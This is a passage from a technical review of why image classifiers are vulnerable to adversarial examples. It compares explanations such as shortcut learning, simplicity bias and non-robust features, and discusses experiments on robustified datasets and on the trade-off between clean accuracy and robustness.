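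Relying on a single feature makes a network easier to attack. Suppose reversing any one of the 50 coordinates takes a change of 0.1. A classifier that follows the majority of the coordinates would withstand perturbations of length up to 0.5, because the adversary would have to reverse 25 of them. A classifier that uses only one coordinate would fail at 0.1. When Shah and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that worked on many inputs at once, over 99% of it fell on the simplest feature. Different architectures had learned the same feature, so the attack also transferred between them.

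This is nearly the opposite of Tsipras and colleagues' model, in which a classifier is fragile because it pools many weak features. Real images seem closer to the pooling model, since Allen-Zhu and Li needed many features to rebuild the perturbations that fooled a standard network. The simple feature also isn't necessarily the less robust one. Szegedy and colleagues needed changes of about 0.06 per pixel to fool networks on handwritten digits, while about 0.009 per value is enough on CIFAR-10, so the networks probably ignored the more fragile half of the combined images.

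However, networks can favor a simple feature over a larger one. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer will learn a linear coordinate and barely change its starting weights on a three-band coordinate, even if the classes are much closer together in the linear one. We can't easily check whether anything similar happens in photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence for such an extreme bias came from partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

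### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for a way to predict which feature a network will prefer. They made images that varied in colour, shape and texture, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify each property from the upper layers of an untrained network. Colour was the easiest to identify, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on data in which two of the properties predicted the label equally well. The networks preferred colour to shape and shape to texture, the same order as before training.

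In a second experiment, the easier feature was also less reliable. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half of each list, while the hard feature depended on a nonlinear combination of values in the second half. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the network learned to use it when the easy feature was uninformative. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on the easy feature.

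Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave the two influences separate names. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract and use it. Their inputs have 100 coordinates and contain a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

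Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors, and the amplifications $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control availability. The sign of the core feature matched the label in 90% of cases. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would give the shortcut some weight. The researchers therefore subtracted that classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's to get a bias score between −1 and 1.

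When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. At an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 85%, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Networks with nonlinear activations were more biased than linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also used several approximations to derive a rule for very wide two-layer ReLU networks. If feature $i$ has class averages $\mu_i$ and $-\mu_i$ before it is amplified by $\alpha_i$, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger $\alpha_i\mu_i$. A core feature with 90% predictivity has an average of about 1.28, and a shortcut with 85% has about 1.04, so the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. But the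 two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the rule predicts which sensitivity is larger but gives little indication of how much larger.

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle was four times as available as the square, a ResNet-18 relied on it too much, even if its colour was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved that accuracy.

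### A shortcut preferred to a perfect feature

In most of these cases, the better feature was imperfect or harder to extract. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear classifier a *stable* feature, meaning one whose relationship with the label never changes, that was both perfect and linear. Each input was

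$$x = (10z,\; y,\; \delta_1, \dots, \delta_{298})$$

where $y$ is the label, $1$ or $-1$, and the $\delta$ values are random noise. The shortcut $z$ equals $y$ in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The classifier could have copied the second coordinate and been right every time. After training on 1,000 examples with the usual loss, it got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

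The classifier relies on the shortcut because training favours a large margin. On this data, training approaches the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 for its true label. Using $y$ alone requires a weight of 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same score on the 90% of examples where the shortcut is right. The classifier can handle the exceptions by memorising their noise.

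Suppose only one training example is an exception. We can give the shortcut a weight of 0.15 and add 0.0085 times the exception's noise vector, multiplied by its label. All 1,000 examples then typically have a score of about 1 or more, but the weight vector has a length of only 0.21. The margin is nearly five times that of the stable feature alone. The memorised noise doesn't help with a new exception, so the classifier gets it wrong. In the experiment about 100 examples were exceptions, and memorising that many takes a longer weight vector. The theorem can hold when exceptions make up almost a tenth of the training set, if the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise coordinates. It can apply even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples.

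This is compatible with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models have little bias, because their inputs contained no extra noise coordinates that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions. If we remove the noise from the example of Puli and colleagues, the classifier with the largest margin uses only the stable feature, so a large shortcut alone is not enough to mislead a linear classifier.

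The proposed remedy is to encourage *uniform* margins, meaning the same score for every example's true label. The stable feature produces uniform margins on its own, but a shortcut raises the score of some examples and lowers that of others. Puli and colleagues proved that if there are more examples than coordinates, a linear classifier with uniform margins on this data uses only the stable feature.

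They tested four losses that penalise very high scores. One adds $\lambda f(x)^2$ to the usual loss, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's score. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for instance, the loss on an example is lowest when the score for its true label is about 1.18, and rises again beyond that. Another loss multiplies the score $m$ for the true label by $1 - \sigma(m/T)$ before computing the usual loss, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $T$ a constant. Its minimum is at about $1.28T$. (The paper gives $0.278T$, which is the value of the reduced score at that point.)

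They then tried the losses on three datasets with known shortcuts. In CelebA the task is to identify blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In Waterbirds the shortcut is the background, and in CivilComments, a collection of online comments, toxicity is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut, averaged over two runs:

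| Loss | Shortcut labels for tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| With squared-score penalty | Yes | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Standard | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| With squared-score penalty | No | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The gains are large, but they don't confirm the explanation, because Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed the same penalty based on a different theory, in which learning one feature reduces the gradient for the others. Puli and colleagues object that a condition of that theory fails in their linear example, where the penalty still works. They also argue that simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation, because both features in their example are linear and because simplicity bias doesn't explain why training fails to pick up the better feature later.

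### Language and multimodal models

Work from 2025 and 2026 describes similar preferences in models that handle language. *Chimera* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on questions about diagrams and attributed some of their answers to remembered facts or patterns in the wording rather than to the diagram. *TopoPerception* (2025) warns that some test questions about images can be answered from their text alone. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists length, tone and sycophancy as known shortcuts in reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers.

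*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that respond to an irrelevant visual cue instead of the spoken or written instruction they should follow. During training, task A always comes with cue A and task B with cue B. The test pairs the instruction for A with the cue for B and counts how often the robot attempts B. The shifted-label set uses the same idea.

But most of these shortcuts are robust in the sense used for images. A tiny perturbation won't make a long answer short or remove a visible object from a scene. The findings show that shortcut preferences also occur outside image classifiers, but they provide little evidence about non-robust features.

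### Easier to learn, or only numerous?

In several of these experiments, the property that makes a feature easy to learn also makes it robust. If a feature has 64 times the amplification of another, an adversary needs a perturbation about 64 times as long to change it by the same amount. In the linear example of Puli and colleagues, an adversary with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 can lower the stable feature's correlation with the label from $1$ to $-1$, but can lower the shortcut's only from 0.8 to 0.6. The shortcut is therefore the robust feature by the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, and standard training favors it over the non-robust stable feature. Uniform margins would stop the classifier from relying on the shortcut but make it easier to fool with a small perturbation.

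A weak feature can still be easy to learn if it occurs in many places. Hermann and colleagues count repetition as a form of amplification, and repetition makes the non-robust pattern faster to learn in the model of Li and Li. But that pattern is more fragile than the robust one only against the $\ell_\infty$ adversary of their model. In their simulation, an $\ell_2$ adversary would need a perturbation of length 2 to erase the single robust patch and $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, to erase the fifteen "non-robust" ones. Whenever the weaker pattern has the larger sum of cubed strengths, and so grows faster, it is also harder for an $\ell_2$ adversary to erase.

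Repetition therefore can't easily explain why standard networks are so fragile under an $\ell_2$ budget. Goh's summed features for trucks and frogs suggest that having many directions matters for a different reason. Each sum is much more predictive than any one of its directions but no larger, and so no more available. If real networks use features like these, they probably do so because the features help to predict the label, not because they are easy to learn.

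The order in which networks learn features could help to decide this. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) argues that robust features come first, at least in a simplified additive model. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent has learned a share of

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t$$

of the weight along direction $i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data in that direction. With $\eta = 0.5$, ten steps are enough to learn 99.9% of the weight for a variance of 1 but only 4.9% for a variance of 0.01. The directions with more variance are also the more robust ones if they line up with the true signal. Li and Li proved the opposite order for their patches.

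The experiments on real images are less direct. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) found that networks learn to classify individual images in a similar order, but this order doesn't show which features they use. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a ResNet-18's internal response to clean images with its response to corrupted versions of them. In the early layers, the two responses were most similar near the start of training and then became less similar.

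They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and froze its early layers partway through, which raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 42.5%. This suggests that standard training first finds fairly stable low-level features and later replaces or modifies them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fragile features are the easiest to learn. However, the corruptions were changes such as noise and blur, and features that withstand those may not withstand adversarial perturbations.

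This view fits best if "easiest to learn" means least complex. A cow's shape may be large and robust but require many nonlinear steps to extract, while faint patterns may need only a few. That would agree with Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust classification takes a larger network. But when Shah and colleagues trained networks adversarially on their artificial data, the networks still used none of the complex features. On CIFAR-10, though, adversarial training makes networks much more robust. If the robust features of photographs are more complex than the non-robust ones, the difference must be less extreme than in the artificial data, or adversarial training would not have found them.

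## Where the explanations disagree and what the tests show

All the views can explain why small perturbations fool a network, and each offers some explanation of why networks trained on the relabelled sets do better than chance. They differ on whether non-robust predictive features exist independently of the kind of network trained, whether standard training would produce robust networks on data without those features, and how many adversarial examples use them.

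### Does the signal exist apart from one kind of network?

If non-robust features are patterns in photographs, any learner that can detect them should be able to use them, whatever its architecture or training objective. If the relabelled sets mainly copy the source network, as Wallace argued, a new network should learn less from them the more it differs from the source. On the superposition view, fragility also depends on the network, so attacks should transfer only between networks that arrange their features in similar ways.

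Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that those that learn more from the shifted-label set are also easier to fool with attacks transferred from a ResNet-50. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks and found the same relationship.

The data view predicts this relationship, but it rests on only five data points, and similarity to the ResNet-50 could produce it alone. An architecture that processes images much as a ResNet-50 does would learn more from the ResNet-50's perturbations and share more of its weaknesses, whatever caused those weaknesses.

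Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied the training objective instead. Besides ordinary supervised training, they used three methods that learn from images without labels:

- *Contrastive learning* trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images.
- *Masked image modelling* hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
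- A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise that has been added to an image.

Each method produces an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on those numbers.

Their non-robust training set is a close relative of the relabelled sets. For each labelled image, they took another image at random and changed it by at most 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, so that a standard network's internal representation of it moved towards that of the labelled image. The result looks like the random image but has the other image's label. They built a robust set in the same way, using an adversarially trained network and no limit on the size of the change. The score is the accuracy a method reaches with one of these sets, divided by the accuracy it reaches with ordinary images:

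| Dataset and training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, worst of the four methods | 0.672 | 0.134 |

A contrastive encoder trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images reached about 78.5% accuracy, so a score of 0.433 corresponds to roughly 34%, which is above chance but far below the result for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

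But the comparison between the two sets isn't entirely fair. The images in the non-robust set look like ordinary photographs, and training an encoder on them without labels doesn't reward it for preserving a faint pattern. Li and colleagues trained the linear classifier on the same set, where the visible content is unrelated to the labels. If the encoder has kept the visible content and dropped the faint pattern, its output contains little that the classifier can use to predict the labels. In the robust set, however, the visible content matches the label. The low scores may therefore show that these methods don't learn faint patterns, rather than that photographs don't contain them.

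A further experiment avoids part of this problem. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from the label-free networks themselves. They started from random noise, so there was no visible content to compete with the patterns. They then trained new networks with each method and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
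|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

The first row is the most informative, because features from the other sources weren't very useful even to the method that produced them. Contrastive learning can clearly pick up faint patterns, since it reached 60% with those from another contrastive network. A supervised network reached only 18.71% with the same patterns, even though it had the labels and could have used any pattern that predicts them. Starting from real images instead of noise gave 41.80% for contrastive learning and 22.18% for supervised training. The two kinds of training therefore seem to rely on largely different faint patterns.

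Attacks showed the same division by training method. They transferred poorly between methods, even when the architecture was the same, but transferred well between a supervised ResNet-50 and two other supervised architectures, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3. The division isn't absolute, because a simple attack that pushed the encoder's output away from its original value lowered classification accuracy from 78.51% to 33.20%. An attack that maximised the full contrastive loss lowered it only to 70.31%.

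These results limit the data view without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature by its correlation with the label, so a pattern that helps label frogs counts as useful even if it doesn't help fill in a missing patch. Li and colleagues require more than this definition does. The backdoor comparison also goes too far, because a backdoor predicts the label only where someone has inserted it, whereas the ImageNet networks that reached 50% accuracy on fine detail alone used patterns that nobody had inserted. Still, a network's training objective evidently has a large influence on which of the available patterns it uses.

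The biomedical study by Mouton and colleagues shows that the effect isn't limited to everyday photographs. But the source and new networks had the same architecture, a version of a wide residual network, so the study can't show that the patterns don't depend on the network.

Mouton and colleagues also tested how the features hold up when image quality changes. They compared standard with adversarially trained networks on the original test images and on versions with noise, blur, altered contrast and other corruptions:

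| Dataset | Training | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retina) | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST (retina) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

When the images were corrupted, networks trained only on the random-label sets generally lost about as much accuracy as the standard ones. So on most of these datasets, though not PneumoniaMNIST, the non-robust features also behaved like shortcuts, since they failed when conditions changed without any adversary. The corruptions were artificial, and noise and blur tend to destroy faint detail, so images from a different hospital might give a different result.

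A faint pattern may also depend on the image around it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The standard network alone was right on 10.00% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.28%. The paper attributes the standard network's errors on the second group to non-robust features that happen to point to the wrong class. We should expect some of these errors, because a useful feature only has to match the label more often than not. But any two networks will disagree on some images, so non-robust features may not explain all of the 4.28%.

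The standard network classified 31.8% of the images in that group correctly once their high frequencies were removed. When Zhang and colleagues transferred those high frequencies to other images, the network repeated the original mistake in only 0.17% of cases. The test design favoured a low figure, because both networks had classified the receiving images correctly and those images kept their own low frequencies. Still, the result suggests that the effect of fine detail often depends on the rest of the image. This agrees with Kumano and colleagues' finding that networks learned nothing about CIFAR-10 from perturbations added to pure noise.

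A more decisive experiment would use no source network. Researchers could filter ordinary photographs to leave only fine detail with an $\ell_2$ norm below the perturbation budget, so that an adversary could erase all of it. They could then train encoders on the filtered images with all four methods and several unrelated architectures, and fit the linear classifiers with the true labels. If every combination did well on new filtered images, the patterns would be a property of the photographs. If only supervised convolutional networks did well, the data view would need to be much narrower.

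### Does the data or the training procedure create the preference?

The data view predicts that standard training will produce a robust network if the images contain no useful non-robust features. The theorems on gradient descent suggest otherwise, since they show that training on certain artificial data produces a fragile network even though robust features would be enough. Feature purification also predicts a fragile network, because standard training would add dense mixtures to whatever robust features the network learned.

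The closest available test is the robustified set of Ilyas and colleagues. They built it in three steps.

1. Train a network adversarially. Let $g(x)$ be the values in its second-to-last layer, which are the features that its final linear classifier uses.
2. For each training image $x$, start from another training image chosen at random and adjust its pixels to make the two sets of features match:
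$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$
For CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps of size 0.1.
3. Put the resulting image $x_r$ in the new training set with the label of $x$.

Starting from a random image removes the other features, because a feature that the adversarially trained network ignores should keep roughly the value it had in that image, which is unrelated to the label. The method assumes that matching one group of features does not change the rest.

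As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set in the same way from a standard network. Those images mostly still look like their starting images. They then used standard training on each set and tested the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They also tried starting from noise instead of a random image:

| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
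|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Robustified, from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robustified, from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Control, from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Control, from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

The training procedure was standard throughout, so the difference between 4.49% and 48.20% must come from the images. The control rules out the possibility that rebuilding the images makes networks robust regardless of which features survive. Ilyas and colleagues also got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the source network.

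Adversarial training on the original images does much better, however, with robust accuracy of 82.48% and 70.90% at the two budgets. Part of the gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained on the robustified set had 77.33% robust accuracy on its training images, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. About half of the drop therefore occurs between the rebuilt training and test images, and the other half between rebuilt and ordinary test images.

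The 77.33% is a problem for the view that fragility comes only from the data. Under attack, the model misclassified nearly a quarter of the training images, although Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove every non-robust feature from them. Either the removal was incomplete or standard training itself produced some of the fragility.

#### Whether the robustness is real

Ilyas and colleagues attacked networks trained on the robustified set with up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different attack loss, and accuracy changed by no more than two points. But both attacks follow gradients. If the loss is almost flat around an image, its gradient gives the attack little guidance, so more steps won't necessarily help.

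Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found this problem while developing their own method for making robust training sets. Their algorithm adjusts the images so that a kernel classifier (a mathematical stand-in for an infinitely wide network) fitted to them can withstand PGD. On handwritten digits with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, it raised robust accuracy from 0.07% to 42.94%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. But networks trained on the adjusted images had vanishing gradients, and attacks that didn't depend on those gradients succeeded. Tsilivis and colleagues report that networks trained on the robustified set of Ilyas and colleagues fail in the same way once the perturbation is large enough.

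Li and colleagues re-examined the robustified set with AutoAttack, a suite of several attacks that includes one without gradients. They noted that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, and that this matters a great deal:

| Augmentation in training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$, ε = 0.5 | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
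| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Most of the original result therefore holds under AutoAttack at the original budget. Ilyas and colleagues measured 21.85% with PGD, and AutoAttack leaves about 19% with ordinary augmentation. At the $\ell_\infty$ budget, AutoAttack gave 12.37%, only two points below PGD's 14.35%. The $\ell_\infty$ figures are low mainly because that budget is larger, allowing perturbations up to about 0.87 in Euclidean length. Vanishing gradients therefore explain little of the robustness in the original experiment, although they may matter more without augmentation or at other budgets.

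Li and colleagues also trained encoders on robustified images with the three label-free methods. Against AutoAttack at 4/255, the worst of the four methods had 0.23% robust accuracy with images from a supervised source and 1.16% with images from a contrastive one. Li and colleagues conclude that robust features alone don't make a network robust and that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability.

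The second part of that conclusion is better supported than the comparison between methods. These images came from source models trained against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, and even supervised training on them gave only 3.52% and 2.21% robust accuracy, so the other methods had hardly any robustness to lose. Repeating the comparison at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, where supervised training on the original robustified set gave 48%, would show much more clearly whether robustness depends on the training method.

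The data and the training procedure both affect robust accuracy. Changing only the images raised it more than tenfold at the smaller budget, and changing only the training procedure raised it even more. The tests don't establish whether standard training uses non-robust features because robust ones predict the label imperfectly, or would use them anyway.

To separate those possibilities, researchers could relabel a very large set of photographs with an adversarially trained network's answers and keep only the photographs whose answers the strongest available attacks fail to change. A robust rule would then fit every label, and a new network with the same architecture could represent it. If standard training on this set produced a robust network, imperfect robust features would be the likely cause of the usual fragility. If the network were still fragile, the cause would have to be a bias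 in training, because the robust rule would leave no errors for other features to correct.

### How many adversarial examples are defects?

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't use features of the data, but their view implies that these examples aren't the main problem. Nakkiran's attack can find such examples for nearly every image. Superposition makes it harder to separate adversarial examples that come from the data from those that come from the network, because interference between features is a property of the network but can still be the same in many networks.

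The test by Crawford and colleagues sorts adversarial examples by how much they change the average output probabilities of four other networks trained in the same way as the target. If $\bar f$ is that average, an adversarial image $x'$ made from $x$ gets the score

$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x')\big)}{\text{average JS between clean images of the two classes}}$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The two classes are the image's original class and the one the attack produces. If clean frogs and trucks typically differ by 0.8, and an attack that turns a frog into a "truck" changes the average output by 0.04, its score is 0.05. The other networks have barely reacted, so the attack has probably exploited a defect of one network. A score near 1 means that they react as if the frog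 had become a truck.

Crawford and colleagues tested the score in two ways. They first used an attack like Nakkiran's to build relabelled training sets from low-scoring examples. Networks trained on these sets had 11.3% clean accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD. They then applied small random changes to the adversarial images, such as flips, crops and rotations, of the same kinds used to train the attacked network. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. So new networks learn less from low-scoring examples, and small changes to the images are much more likely to remove the target label.

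The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a score below 0.1, for several $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Crawford and colleagues didn't test every network at every budget.

| Budget | Standard training | Robustified set | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
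| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

With standard training, defects account for most of the weakest attacks but almost none at the usual budget of 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, their share falls more slowly, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255.

The defects can't disappear as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255. But a larger budget changes which perturbation PGD finds. PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target label until it runs out of steps, and with a larger budget it apparently lowers the loss further by changing features that other networks share. Nakkiran's attack deliberately avoided those features and still succeeded at 8/255. Most images therefore seem to have both kinds of adversarial example nearby, and the share that counts as defects depends on the budget and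 on what the attack optimises.

The two kinds also respond differently to training. Crawford and colleagues found that defects lie in narrow dips of the loss, so they tried *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which trains a network to keep its loss low under small changes to its parameters rather than to the pixels. This reduced the share of defects at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to change shared features stayed at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. If the two kinds were one weakness, a method that reduced one would probably have affected the other.

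A high score is weaker evidence that the attack has changed a feature of the data, because networks trained the same way can share weaknesses. The perturbation that fools every trained network in the cluster model of Frei and colleagues would get a high score, and so would the attacks that transferred in the superposition experiments.

#### The robustified set again

Crawford and colleagues used the score to investigate why networks trained on the robustified set are less robust than adversarially trained ones. At a budget of 8/255, the network they trained on that set had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at that budget had low scores, so over 90% changed features that the other networks shared. This suggests that the robustified set's lack of protection against defects is not the main reason for the gap.

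Crawford and colleagues then repeated the rebuilding procedure, using the network trained on the robustified set as the source. If this network had learned the same features as the adversarially trained network, the new images should have looked like the images they were meant to match. Instead they looked like their starting images, as images built from a standard network do. Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged. They explain this by citing Springer and colleagues' finding that robust and non-robust features are entangled, so a standard network can learn the fragile parts of a robust pattern.

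Defects matter more at smaller budgets than this conclusion suggests. At 3/255, adversarial training gave 83.2% robust accuracy, while the network trained on the robustified set had 42.2%, and 40.3% of the successful attacks on that network were defects. Defects could account for a sizeable part of the gap at this budget.

The re-emergence also has more than one possible explanation. Entanglement would cause it, but so would dense mixtures that standard training adds to robust features. Crawford and colleagues write that features depend on both the dataset and how a network processes its input, whereas the original claim was that non-robust features are simply patterns in the data.

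A better sorting method would compare networks that share as little as possible except the kind of photograph they learn from. The group could include convolutional networks and transformers, trained with supervised and contrastive methods on separate halves of the data. Attacks that changed the predictions of only those networks similar to the target would point to the architecture or the training method. For attacks that changed the predictions of every network, researchers could build a shifted-label set and check whether a new network learned to classify clean images from it. Only attacks that passed both tests would be strong candidates for exploiting features of the data.

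### Which views are compatible

Several of the views describe different stages of one process. The data view concerns which predictive patterns photographs contain. The accounts based on gradient descent and ease of learning concern which of those patterns training selects. Feature purification and superposition concern how a network stores the selected patterns. Wallace's argument concerns a later stage, in which perturbations carry some of the source network's knowledge into another training set.

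A single example can therefore fit more than one view. The fooling direction in the cluster model and the dense direction of Allen-Zhu and Li are both useful non-robust features of the data, but networks become fragile along them because of how training selects or stores features. The copying view is compatible with both, since a new network can copy a feature that is also a real pattern in the data.

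The model of Tsipras and colleagues and the cluster model can't both be true of the same dataset at the same perturbation budget. In the first, every highly accurate classifier is fragile, so better training can't provide robustness without a loss of accuracy. In the second, an equally accurate robust classifier exists, but training fails to find it. Nobody knows which model better describes CIFAR-10, because a better training method or a larger network might recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

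## What this means for making networks robust

If non-robust features carry information about the label, a network that stops using them should make more mistakes on clean images. It usually does, but the drop in accuracy varies widely between datasets and has shrunk over the years. Part of the drop may come from too little training data rather than from the loss of those features.

### The cost in clean accuracy

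*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. It fitted a curve to the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. Along that curve, the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation needed to fool a network falls from about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. But the networks differ in many ways besides the features they use, so the trend may have other causes.

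A more direct test compares an adversarially trained network with a standard one of the same architecture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) does this for models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests its entries with AutoAttack. The gaps below are averages over the models for which Bunzel had the accuracy of a standard network with exactly the same architecture. The last two columns describe the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 is a 100-class companion to CIFAR-10.

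| Dataset and budget | Average gap in clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of most robust model | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | −4.0 points | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | −7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | −14.0 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | −8.5 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The gaps are rough because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published papers and model collections, which used different training recipes. The ImageNet baselines use an older recipe even though a better one exists, so that gap is probably too small. The averages also include models from as early as 2018, which makes them a poor guide to the best current methods. (The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.)

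The first row shows that much of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable. In 2019, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues had 90.83% clean accuracy and 70.90% robust accuracy at this perturbation budget. The best model in the table does much better on both, and its clean accuracy slightly exceeds the 95.25% of their *standard* ResNet-50. It is a different and much larger network, and the best standard model on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%, so this comparison doesn't show that robustness has no effect on clean accuracy. But it does show that a network can reach 95% without relying on features that an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.5 would reverse in most images.

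Recent methods still face a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to adversarially trained networks that made a ResNet-18 more robust on CIFAR-10 but modestly reduced its clean accuracy. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with standard training and then switches to adversarial training. It reports better clean accuracy and similar or better robustness, with 8–25% less training computation because the first phase needs no attacks.

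That result fits feature purification, in which adversarial training can repair a standard network with small changes to its weights. Wang and colleagues' theory is less convincing because it assumes that the final network's expected loss is no higher than the average over all rounds of training. This may not hold if later rounds use harder examples.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues makes the trade-off unavoidable on their artificial data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images are different because the classes are too far apart for small perturbations to confuse them. They call a dataset *$r$-separated* if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They then measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images with different labels:

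| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
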